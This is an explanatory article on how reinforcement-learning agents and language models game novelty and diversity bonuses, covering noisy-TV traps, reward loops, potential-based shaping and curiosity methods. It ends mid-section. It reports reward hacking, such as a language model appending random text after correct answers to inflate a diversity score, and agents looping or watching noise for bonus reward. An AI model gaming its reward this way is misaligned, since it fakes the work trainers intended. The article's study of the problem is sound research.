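# How policies game novelty and diversity bonuses

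## Why trainers reward novelty, and what gaming the reward means

A novelty or diversity bonus is an extra reward that trainers add so that a machine-learning system keeps trying new things. In a maze, they may give the bonus for each square the system has not visited before. When training a language model, they may give it for answers that differ from one another. The idea goes back to research on artificial curiosity in the 1990s, and trainers of language models took it up in the 2020s. Systems trained this way often find an easy way to collect the bonus without any useful exploration, which researchers call gaming the reward.

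### Policies, rewards and exploration

Novelty and diversity bonuses are used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from the results of its own actions rather than from worked examples. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic cycle. At each time step, the system, or agent, is in some state and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent selects actions according to its policy, which is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The task reward is the part of the reward given for doing what the trainer actually wants, such as reaching an exit or answering correctly.

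*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models, with the prompt plus the text written so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the model as the policy. An episode is one complete answer. The task reward is typically zero at every token except the last, when a checker or another model scores the whole answer.

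An agent has to gather its own data, so it must balance using what it has learned against exploring further. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The gambler may never find the best machine after settling on whichever paid best in the first few pulls, but continuing to spread pulls evenly wastes most of them. Simple remedies make some of the agent's actions random. A novelty bonus is more directed because it rewards the agent for going where it has little experience.

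### Why the task reward is not enough

One reason trainers add a bonus is that the task reward can be too rare to learn from. The chance of reaching a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step solution about 12% of the time, but a 100-step solution only about three times in 100,000.

Common training methods for language models make this worse. They sample several answers to one prompt, called a response group, and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the policy has nothing to learn from. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and found that training directly on them brought little or no improvement. *POPE* (2026) points out that the same training meanwhile keeps sharpening the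 model on easy problems. A bonus gives the policy something to learn from before its first success.

The other reason is collapse, the narrowing of a policy during training to a few repeated behaviours or answers. Researchers usually track it through entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p log p

With two options at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). It falls to 0.33 at 90% and 10%, and to 0.06 at 99% and 1%.

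*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains why a policy's entropy tends to fall during training. Training raises the probability of actions that did better than average. This makes the distribution more peaked if the action was already likely, and flatter if it was unlikely. A competent model's likely answers are mostly good ones, so the overall effect is a more peaked distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. Entropy collapse often improves a model's first answer while lowering pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

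Users of several chatbots can see a similar narrowing. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put one-word requests to 105 language models, up to eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick a word. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found the effect in longer texts too, with stories by instruction-tuned models varying much less in content than stories by the base versions of the same models. Reinforcement learning is only part of the cause. In the three open training pipelines that Parikh examined, the largest step towards the common answers came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A bonus added after that stage would have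 to restore variety the model had already lost.

A drop in entropy is not always harmful, either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) separates three cases that look alike in the overall figure. A model may stop producing wrong answers, which is successful learning. It may settle on one way of wording a solution, which is harmless for mathematics. Or it may drop valid solution strategies that it used to find, and only this counts as collapse in the paper's stricter sense. The paper measures this collapse by the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies among valid solutions. The number is four when four strategies are equally common, and it approaches one as a single strategy takes over.

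In one set of experiments, a training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but the two models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. At all 12 trained endpoints compared, failed solutions had higher entropy per token than successful ones. A bonus that rewards entropy alone therefore risks rewarding mistakes.

### The combined reward and how it goes wrong

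Most bonuses enter training through a simple sum:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

The trainer picks the weight, which sets how much novelty or variety counts compared with success at the task. A classic novelty bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the policy gains less and less from returning to a familiar state. For language models, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds up the rewards of a group of responses, then adds a weighted score for how much the responses differ. As Yuan notes, bonuses of this kind may change which policy is optimal. The policy that maximizes the sum of task reward and bonus can be one that would rank near the bottom on task reward alone.

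Gaming a bonus means raising it without producing the exploration or variety that the trainer added it to encourage. It is a form of reward hacking, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Trainers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they optimize a measurable proxy. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and hard optimization tends to find the cases where the proxy and the goal diverge. Novelty bonuses are especially vulnerable because novelty is a proxy for exploration, which is itself only a means to later success. More generally, Yang and colleagues point out that each added reward term gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

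An agent can fail at exploration without gaming the bonus. If it searches twenty new corridors and finds no exit, it has still done what the bonus is meant to reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their starting model never solved. Methods with diversity incentives or denser rewards did not get it past zero reward, but adding easier examples to the training set did, with no change to the algorithm. Varied attempts help little when none of them comes close to a correct answer. A trainer who mistook this failure for gaming would try to fix the bonus, when the cause was the choice of problems.

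Trainers cannot tell from the task reward alone whether a policy is exploring as intended or gaming the bonus, because the task reward can stay at zero in the first case and high in the second. They have to look at what the policy did to earn the bonus.

### The exit and the screen

In an invented example, an agent at a fork must choose one of two paths and cannot turn back. One path leads through twenty unseen squares to an exit, which gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The other leads to a room with a screen that shows a new random image at every step. Each observation the agent has not had before earns a bonus of 0.5, with a bonus weight of 1. If the agent does not reach the exit, the episode ends after 200 steps.

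| Route | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the squares to the exit | 10 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 20 |
| Watching the screen | 0 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 100 |

The best policy under the combined reward is to watch the screen, because it keeps showing new images, while each square earns the bonus only once. Reaching the exit also ends the episode, so an agent that completes the task can't collect any more bonus. A better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner, and even a flawless one would choose it.

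Lowering the weight helps up to a point. With weight w, the exit route is worth 10 + 10w and the screen 100w, so the exit is worth more when w is below 1/9. If the episode lasts 2,000 steps, the screen is worth 1,000w, and the weight has to fall below 1/99. With a weight that low, the bonus for all twenty squares totals about a tenth of a point at most, which may be too little to draw an agent down the corridor.

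Researchers call a source of endless, unpredictable and useless observations a "noisy TV", after experiments in the late 2010s that put a television in a simulated maze.

Language models can game a bonus in much the same way. Suppose the task reward is for a correct final answer and the bonus is for differences within the response group. Responses that give the correct answer and stop look much alike. If they each continue into random text after the answer, they are still correct but score as more different. Chen and colleagues saw a model learn to do this during training. Unlike the agent in front of the screen, the model loses none of its task reward, so checking only for correctness does not expose the behavior.

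### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

The agent is rewarded for watching the screen because the bonus treats everything unfamiliar or unpredictable as worth seeing. Statisticians distinguish two sources of unpredictability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced by learning. An agent may not know what lies around a corner, for example, but a single visit settles it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, so seeing a thousand images from the screen doesn't help the agent predict the next one. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that the boundary between the two depends on the model one uses. A coin toss is usually treated as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

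The standard decomposition splits the total uncertainty about an outcome into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if one knew every relevant hidden fact, and epistemic uncertainty is the information those facts carry about the outcome. Many researchers also define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the two definitions can conflict.

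The proof uses two locations and a hidden bit, 0 or 1. At the first location, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. At the second, the observation is the bit itself. Even a million observations at the first location give the agent no information about the bit, while one observation at the second reveals it. Whether uncertainty is learnable therefore depends on which data the agent can get, as well as how much. A good bonus would reward the agent for going to the second location but not for observing more coin flips.

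### Differences of wording and differences of meaning

For text, the corresponding problem is distinguishing a new idea from a new phrasing. Surface diversity is variation in wording or form, and semantic diversity is variation in meaning. "The answer is twelve" and "It comes to 12" differ only in wording.

Surface diversity takes little compute to measure. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) divides the number of unique words in an answer by its total word count, then adds the result to terms for length and punctuation. Fifty different words in random order, with a full stop at the end, would earn the maximum on every term.

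Measures of semantic diversity commonly rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *ExTra* (2026) bases its novelty bonus on the distance between sentence embeddings. Simple rewording has little effect on this distance, but differences in form can still increase it. In a pilot study, Parikh used embeddings to compare models' free-form answers, and ernie-4.5 appeared to have the most unusual content. The distance actually came from its verbosity and formatting. When the models had to answer in one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conformist half and gave no unique answers.

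Such measures are worth further work because a bonus can do what trainers want. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a quality reward combined with a learned measure of semantic diversity, and the responses became both better and more varied. Much depends on two questions: how to define difference so that random images, padding and rewording earn nothing, and how a bonus can keep a policy exploring without becoming the policy's goal.

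## 1990s: unlearnable noise, reward loops and the shaping theorem

By the end of the 1990s, researchers understood that an agent could exploit an added reward by watching something random or by going round in a loop. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the first problem in 1991 and proposed a different reward to avoid it. The second problem appeared in a 1998 experiment with a bicycle. A theorem published in 1999 showed how to design an added reward so that an agent gains nothing by going round in a loop.

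### Rewarding prediction errors

Schmidhuber was working on agents with a world model, a component that learns to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. Researchers often trained such models on data from random actions, which spends much of the training on situations the model already predicts well. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding the agent whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward in modern notation, which amounts to:

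reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two.

The scheme rewards the agent for finding situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, its errors and the reward are meant to shrink, so that the agent gets "bored" and moves on. In a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that the errors don't shrink where the environment is random, so the agent keeps returning to the parts it can never predict.

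Suppose the screen from the earlier example is a single light that is on (1) or off (0) at random at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. An agent that watches the light for 200 steps collects 100 points, although the model has nothing left to learn. A light that strictly alternated between on and off would soon yield no points, because the model would learn the pattern and its error would fall to zero.

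Looking back on this work, Schmidhuber (2006) added in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* that a predictor's own limits can cause permanent error, just as randomness can. The digits of pi follow a fixed rule, but a small network that cannot work out the rule will get them wrong about as often as random digits. A reward for prediction error would keep the agent watching either sequence.

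### Rewarding improvement instead

The second 1991 paper rewards the agent when the world model gets better, however large its errors are. This is learning progress. The one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang use is:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

Both errors refer to the same transition, and the update is one step of training on it.

Schmidhuber's original version was more elaborate. It had a second component, a confidence module, which learned to estimate how large the model's error would be in a given situation. The agent's goal was to maximize

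E[Σ γ^(t−t₀) Δo_C(t+1)]

where E is the expected value, the sum runs over all time steps t from the present t₀ onward, and Δo_C is the change in the confidence module's estimate. When the module estimates error, a fall counts as positive. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value.

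Under this formula, noise should earn the agent nothing beyond the reward for what the model learns at the start. For the random light, the estimated error settles near 0.5. Single observations may still move the estimate slightly, but a rise reduces the agent's reward by as much as an equal fall increases it. If the estimate changes only while the agent is watching, and γ is 1, the rewards add up to the first estimate minus the last, so the total is bounded no matter how long the agent stays. For the alternating light, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0, so the agent earns 0.5 once and gains nothing more by coming back.

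Schmidhuber tested the idea in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others were deterministic. He measured the world model's error on the deterministic reactions only, since nothing could be learned about the others. The error fell up to ten times faster with the curious agent than with random search. The agent found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them.

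The simpler one-step version is less safe. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the random light, and each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest observation. If the light comes on, the prediction rises to 0.55, the error on that observation drops from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent earns 0.05. If the light is off at the next step, the prediction falls to 0.495 and the agent earns 0.055. Each update makes the model fit the latest observation better, so the agent is rewarded for apparent progress even though the next observation is as unpredictable as before. It earns 0.05 per step on average, or about 10 points in 200 steps. This is a tenth of what it would earn if it were rewarded for raw error, but the reward never runs out unless the updates become smaller.

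One variant in the 1991 paper trains a network to predict the average change in the model's output for each situation, and rewards the agent for the size of that average. Upward and downward changes caused by noise cancel in the average, so the agent isn't rewarded for them. In 2006, Schmidhuber favored a more thorough test, which evaluates the old and new models on everything the agent has observed so far. To his knowledge, no experiment had yet used such a measure. Each evaluation takes more computation as the agent's history grows.

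Testing on the whole history also closes a second loophole. A neural network can forget old knowledge while learning something new, and Bhaskara and Wang point out that a reward computed only on the latest transition gives the agent no reason to avoid this. An agent could in principle learn one room, forget it while learning another, and earn the reward again by relearning the first. Bhaskara and Wang also say that a single error measured after an update is too noisy to show how much of the error is permanent. The estimate becomes accurate only as the model finishes learning, which is late for a signal meant to guide that learning. Attempts to fix these problems continued into the 2020s.

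Even with a perfect measure of learning progress, the agent could be rewarded for learning useless things. If the room beside the exit held a thousand pages of old train timetables, the agent could keep improving its predictions for a long time without going near the exit. In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that building a world model is worthwhile and sets aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat".

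In 2007, Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who worked on robots that develop as children do, argued that learning progress may also drive human curiosity. On their account, a learner prefers activities that are neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. But according to Schmidhuber, several groups were still using the older reward, raw prediction error, in 2004 and 2005, and this was the version that deep-learning researchers scaled up a decade later.

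### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into a different problem, which does not require randomness. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent that has only just learned to stay upright will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so they used shaping, which means adding rewards for steps in the right direction. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, and heading the other way cost it nothing.

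The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle earned the reward while approaching the goal on one half of each circle and received no penalty for moving away on the other.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 meters away and the agent gets one point for each meter it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. If the agent instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 meters, its distance to the goal varies by about 60 meters, so each lap earns about 60 points and the agent passes 1,000 points on its seventeenth lap. It can keep earning points this way until the episode ends.

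Klassen gives a smaller example, in which a row of positions leads to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now adds 3 points and subtracts 2, a net gain of 1. With no time limit and no discounting, going back and forth forever is worth more than the 100 points at the goal.

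The agent received reward for getting closer to the goal but lost none for moving away. Rewarding learning progress would not have fixed this, because the agent was not drawn to anything unpredictable.

### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a trainer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts with a score for each state, called its potential and written Φ (phi). It might be minus the distance to the goal, so that closer states score higher. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

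F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses when it moves to one with a lower score. This is potential-based shaping.

In a three-step episode, the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounting multiplies the second step's reward by γ and the third step's by γ².

| Step | Added reward after discounting |
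|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the first and last scores remain. An episode of T steps works the same way, and mathematicians say that the sum telescopes:

total added reward = γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Everything the agent does in between has dropped out.

Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop that ends where it began adds exactly zero. In Klassen's row of positions, the score rises by 3 with each position, so a move forward adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3. Going back and forth now leaves the agent with only the penalty for two moves.

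When γ is below 1, the added rewards on a loop can sum to more than zero, but the loop still doesn't increase the agent's total. Suppose γ is 0.99, the score at the goal is 0, and the agent is 10 meters from the goal in a state with a score of −10. Going from this state to the goal brings added rewards worth 10 in total. If the agent first takes a 20-step loop back to the same state, the loop brings about 1.82, but the delay reduces the later rewards from 10 to about 8.18, so the total is still 10.

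The theorem follows if the last term, γ^T Φ(end), is zero. Shaping then subtracts Φ(start) from the total of every episode that begins in a given starting state. The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping lowers the total by the same amount for all policies and their ranking doesn't change. The same holds from any state s it reaches later, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) for every available action. Klassen notes that the result also covers near-optimal policies, since a policy that falls slightly short of the best one under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount under the original reward.

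With a bonus of this form, the agent choosing between the exit and the screen would go to the exit. Assuming no discounting, the exit is worth 10 − Φ(start) and the screen is worth −Φ(start), a difference of 10 whether the episode lasts 200 steps or 2,000. The trainer therefore does not have to find a small enough bonus weight.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy score highest unless the trainer knows more about the task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant is a separate case, familiar from utility theory.) Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. A plain novelty bonus with a low enough weight also left the exit as the best choice.

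### The score at the end must be zero

The proof requires γ^T Φ(end) to vanish. In a task that never ends, it vanishes if γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards zero. But most training uses episodes that end, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) used an example with two outcomes to show that the guarantee can then fail.

The agent can move from a state with a score of 0 to either of two final states. The first gives no task reward but has a score of 1,000. The second gives a task reward of 100 and has a score of 10. With γ = 0.99, the totals are as follows.

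| Final state | Task reward | Score Φ | Total with shaping | Total if final scores are set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

The second state is the right choice, but the shaped reward favors the first by a wide margin. In general, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), and in practice γ is nearly always far higher.

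Setting Φ to zero at the end of the episode fixes this. The shaping reward on the final step is then minus the score of the state before it, which cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from shaping along the way. Grześ had earlier proposed adding no shaping reward on the final step, but he later showed that this only moves the problem back one step, because the next-to-last state's score is then left over.

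The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts off. If training stops every episode after 200 steps, the agent's state at step 200 is the final state for that episode. Its score has to count as zero, even though the same state keeps its usual score in episodes that pass through it. A program that looks up Φ in a fixed table will get this wrong unless someone codes the exception.

Without discounting, one alternative is to give all final states the same score, which is harmless because every episode then gains the same amount. This fails when γ is below 1 because the score is multiplied by γ^T, so a positive score favors short episodes and a negative one favors long ones.

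### Other conditions

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states that the discount factor in F must be the one the agent learns with. If F is just the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent can gain reward by staying in a high-scoring state. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 moves from a state with a score of 0 to one with a score of 10, stays there, and ends the episode 100 steps later. It gains 10 on the move and loses 10 at the end, but discounting reduces that loss to 3.7, leaving a gain of 6.3. Under the correct formula, each step of waiting gives a reward of −0.1, and the discounted total is zero.

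The score must also depend only on the state. If it also depends on the action, the term left over at the start is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the agent's first action and can change the ranking. Researchers have extended the theorem to state-action scores, but an agent that uses them must account for this term when comparing actions.

A fixed score is of little use for rewarding novelty, since a place becomes less novel each time the agent visits it. Many researchers had assumed that scores which change during training must settle down before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They let the score depend on time as well as on the state:

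F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in the old state s, and t′ is when it arrives in the new state s′. The sum telescopes as before if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited when it arrived. The paper also reports experiments on agents with random scores that never settled, to demonstrate that the guarantees hold even then. In finite episodes, the last score must still be zero.

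It is easy to subtract the wrong score when the agent leaves a state. Suppose the score is the 1/√N bonus. The agent enters a new state and gets 1. That visit now counts, so a program that looks up the score again when the agent leaves may subtract 0.71, the value for a second visit, and the agent keeps 0.29. In front of a screen that shows a new image at every step, the agent would keep 0.29 per step for as long as it watched, and the noisy-TV problem would return. Storing the score from arrival and subtracting that value prevents this.

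### What the guarantee costs

An added reward that cannot change the best policy can only affect how the agent finds it, but that may still matter a great deal. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid where the agent lost a point for every move, and each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated each square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 10 moves away had a score of −12.5. These scores give the agent information after every move, not just when it reaches the goal. If the scores exactly matched the states' values under the best policy, the agent could recognize a good action by looking one step ahead.

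Devlin and Kudenko describe a proof by Eric Wiewiora that, when the scores Φ stay fixed, an agent with potential-based shaping behaves identically to one without it whose initial value estimates are set to Φ. This holds as long as the agent chooses between actions by the difference in their values. Scores that change over time can influence exploration throughout training, which no choice of initial estimates can reproduce, but the best policy stays the same. Poor scores can slow learning, because the agent has to learn from experience that they are misleading.

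The guarantee is about which policy is best, but training may never find that policy. If the agent's scores do not lead it to the exit, it can spend the whole run without a task reward, as it might have without shaping. Researchers have nevertheless rewritten curiosity bonuses in this form so that the bonuses can guide the search without changing which policy is best.

The guarantee is an obstacle for a trainer who wants variety in the finished policy. Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by two methods, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 80%. The best policy always uses the first method and has an expected reward of 0.9, while using each method half the time has an expected reward of 0.85. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from both figures, so no choice of Φ can make the mixture score higher.

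Even if both methods worked 90% of the time, shaping would not preserve the mixture. Any split of the problems between them would be equally good, so a policy that dropped one method would lose nothing. Shaping might affect which method survives, since it changes what the model tries early in training, but it does not favor keeping both. A bonus that does favor keeping both has to change which policy is best, or at least break the tie, and the theorem then does not protect against gaming.

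In language-model training, the finished answer is the final state, so the condition on final states requires its score to be zero. A trainer could score the unfinished text for originality and reward the model as the score rises, but the score's drop to zero at the last token would cancel that reward. An original answer and a commonplace one that are equally correct would end up with the same total reward.

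## 2016–2019: curious agents and the noisy television

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers brought novelty bonuses to video games, where an agent sees little more than the pixels on a screen. They needed a definition of "new" that worked on images and tried several, including rarely seen screens and places many steps away from any the agent remembered. With some of these bonuses, agents found a source of noise and stayed with it. These agents are long out of date, so their scores are now useful mainly for comparing the bonuses.

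### Counting visits

The square root in the classic 1/√N bonus comes from statistics. The uncertainty of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is ten times smaller after 100 observations than after one. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) note that most theoretical results on exploration rest on this quantity.

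An agent that visits one state 100 times collects a total bonus of about 18.6 (1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + ... + 0.1). If it watches 100 random images, each counts as a first visit and the agent collects 100. The gap widens with time because the total for a single state grows only with the square root of the number of visits.

| What the agent watches | Total after 100 steps | Total after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
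| One unchanging state | 18.6 | 198.5 |
| A television with ten channels, each shown equally often | 50.2 | 618 |
| A new random image at every step | 100 | 10,000 |

The ten channels attract the agent for a while, but the bonus for each one shrinks every time it reappears. Only the endless supply of new images keeps giving a bonus of 1 per step. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment that fits this result, in which visit counts reliably kept agents away from noisy televisions in small grid worlds.

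In a video game, almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels. The count is then nearly always zero, and ordinary play pays as much as random images do. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which similar screens can share. They started from a density model, which estimates how probable each image is, given the images so far. Let p be the model's probability for an image, and p′ its probability after seeing that image once more. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings among n images, then

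p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving these for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

A smaller change in the model implies that the image was more familiar. If one more sighting raises the image's probability from 2% to 2.97%, for example, the pseudo-count is 2. If it raises the probability from 50% to 50.5%, the pseudo-count is about 50.

They checked this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different positions each time the chicken arrives, so the screens differ. The pseudo-count for arriving still started near zero and grew roughly in proportion to the number of arrivals, although it stayed well below the actual count.

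The bonus was most successful in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus consistently got through 15 rooms, and one run later reached 6,600 points.

Whether noise keeps a pseudo-count low depends on the density model. If the model has learned that part of the screen is random, then after enough frames another random pattern will hardly change it, so the pseudo-count will be high. A model that more or less memorizes whole images will keep treating every pattern as new, and the pseudo-count will stay low. Bellemare and colleagues left open how a model should determine which images are alike.

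### Predicting only what the agent can affect

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues returned to rewarding prediction errors, an idea Schmidhuber had proposed and criticized in 1991. Their example of unlearnable noise was leaves moving in a breeze. They considered rewarding learning progress instead but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it for images.

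Some changes in an agent's view come from its own actions. Others are outside its control but can affect it, such as a car with another driver. A third kind, such as leaves moving in the wind, is outside its control and doesn't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted a bonus that covered the first two kinds and ignored the third, so they changed what the agent has to predict.

Their method uses three networks. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and has to work out which action the agent took between them, and its mistakes train the encoder. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features. The bonus is the forward model's error:

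bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η (eta) sets the size of the bonus.

The leaves' movement does not help the inverse model tell whether the agent turned left or right, so training does not push the encoder to represent the leaves. If the features contain nothing about the leaves, the leaves can't cause an error in predicting the features. But the encoder may also drop things that matter to the agent and do not reveal its last action, such as the car.

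The researchers tested the bonus in VizDoom, a research platform built on the game *Doom*, using a map of nine rooms with a single reward for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always learned to find the vest with the bonus but never did with the task reward alone. From 350 steps away, it succeeded in about two-thirds of the runs with the bonus, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels never did. The researchers then returned to the shorter distance and covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still solved the task, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved it without the noise, struggled.

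This noise changed regardless of what the agent did. An agent with a remote control can instead cause the noise itself, by pressing a button that switches a television to a random channel. The change of picture is then the best evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the training that filters out the leaves keeps information about the television in the features. If the encoder processes one image at a time, the features have to record something about which picture is showing, because the inverse model can detect a change only by comparing them. The forward model must then predict the new picture. Its input includes the button press but not the channel that will come up, so the error never goes away.

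### The television in the maze

The following year, several of the same researchers joined a team at OpenAI to find out what agents do when curiosity is their only reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran such agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for instance, an agent rewarded only with a point for each step it stays alive will play well.

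The study compared four kinds of input for the forward model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, were useful but somewhat unstable. Pathak's features did better, and agents using them outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Surprisingly, agents using features from an untrained encoder with random weights did so in 70%.

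The agents scored points even though the score was not part of their reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers already guide players towards new sights, so seeking novelty often raises the score. Dying also sends the agent back to the start, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so dying earns little curiosity reward.

The novelty bonus and the game's score did not always reward the same behavior. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that in *Pong*, the curious agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. In a bowling game, the agent outplayed agents trained on the score. The researchers think it did well because the scoreboard's unpredictable flashing after a strike attracted it.

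Burda and colleagues did not see noise trap an agent in these games, so they built a 3D maze of nine rooms where it might. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

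The television slowed learning drastically, both with Pathak's features and with random ones, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. Other accounts made the result sound more absolute. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), for example, wrote in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent of this kind would eventually stay in front of the television forever.

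Better prediction would not have removed the noisy television's attraction. Burda and colleagues define their bonus as −log p, where p is the probability that the forward model gave to what happened. In practice they used the squared error, which is equivalent under a simple assumption about the noise. With ten equally likely channels, even a perfect model can only give each one a probability of 0.1, so every press of the button gives a bonus of −log 0.1, or about 2.3. With 100 channels, the bonus is 4.6. Walking down a familiar corridor gives almost no bonus, because the model can predict what comes next.

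### Predicting the output of a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept the prediction error but gave the agent something else to predict. They took a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trained it. It turns each image into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the images that the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

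bonus = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

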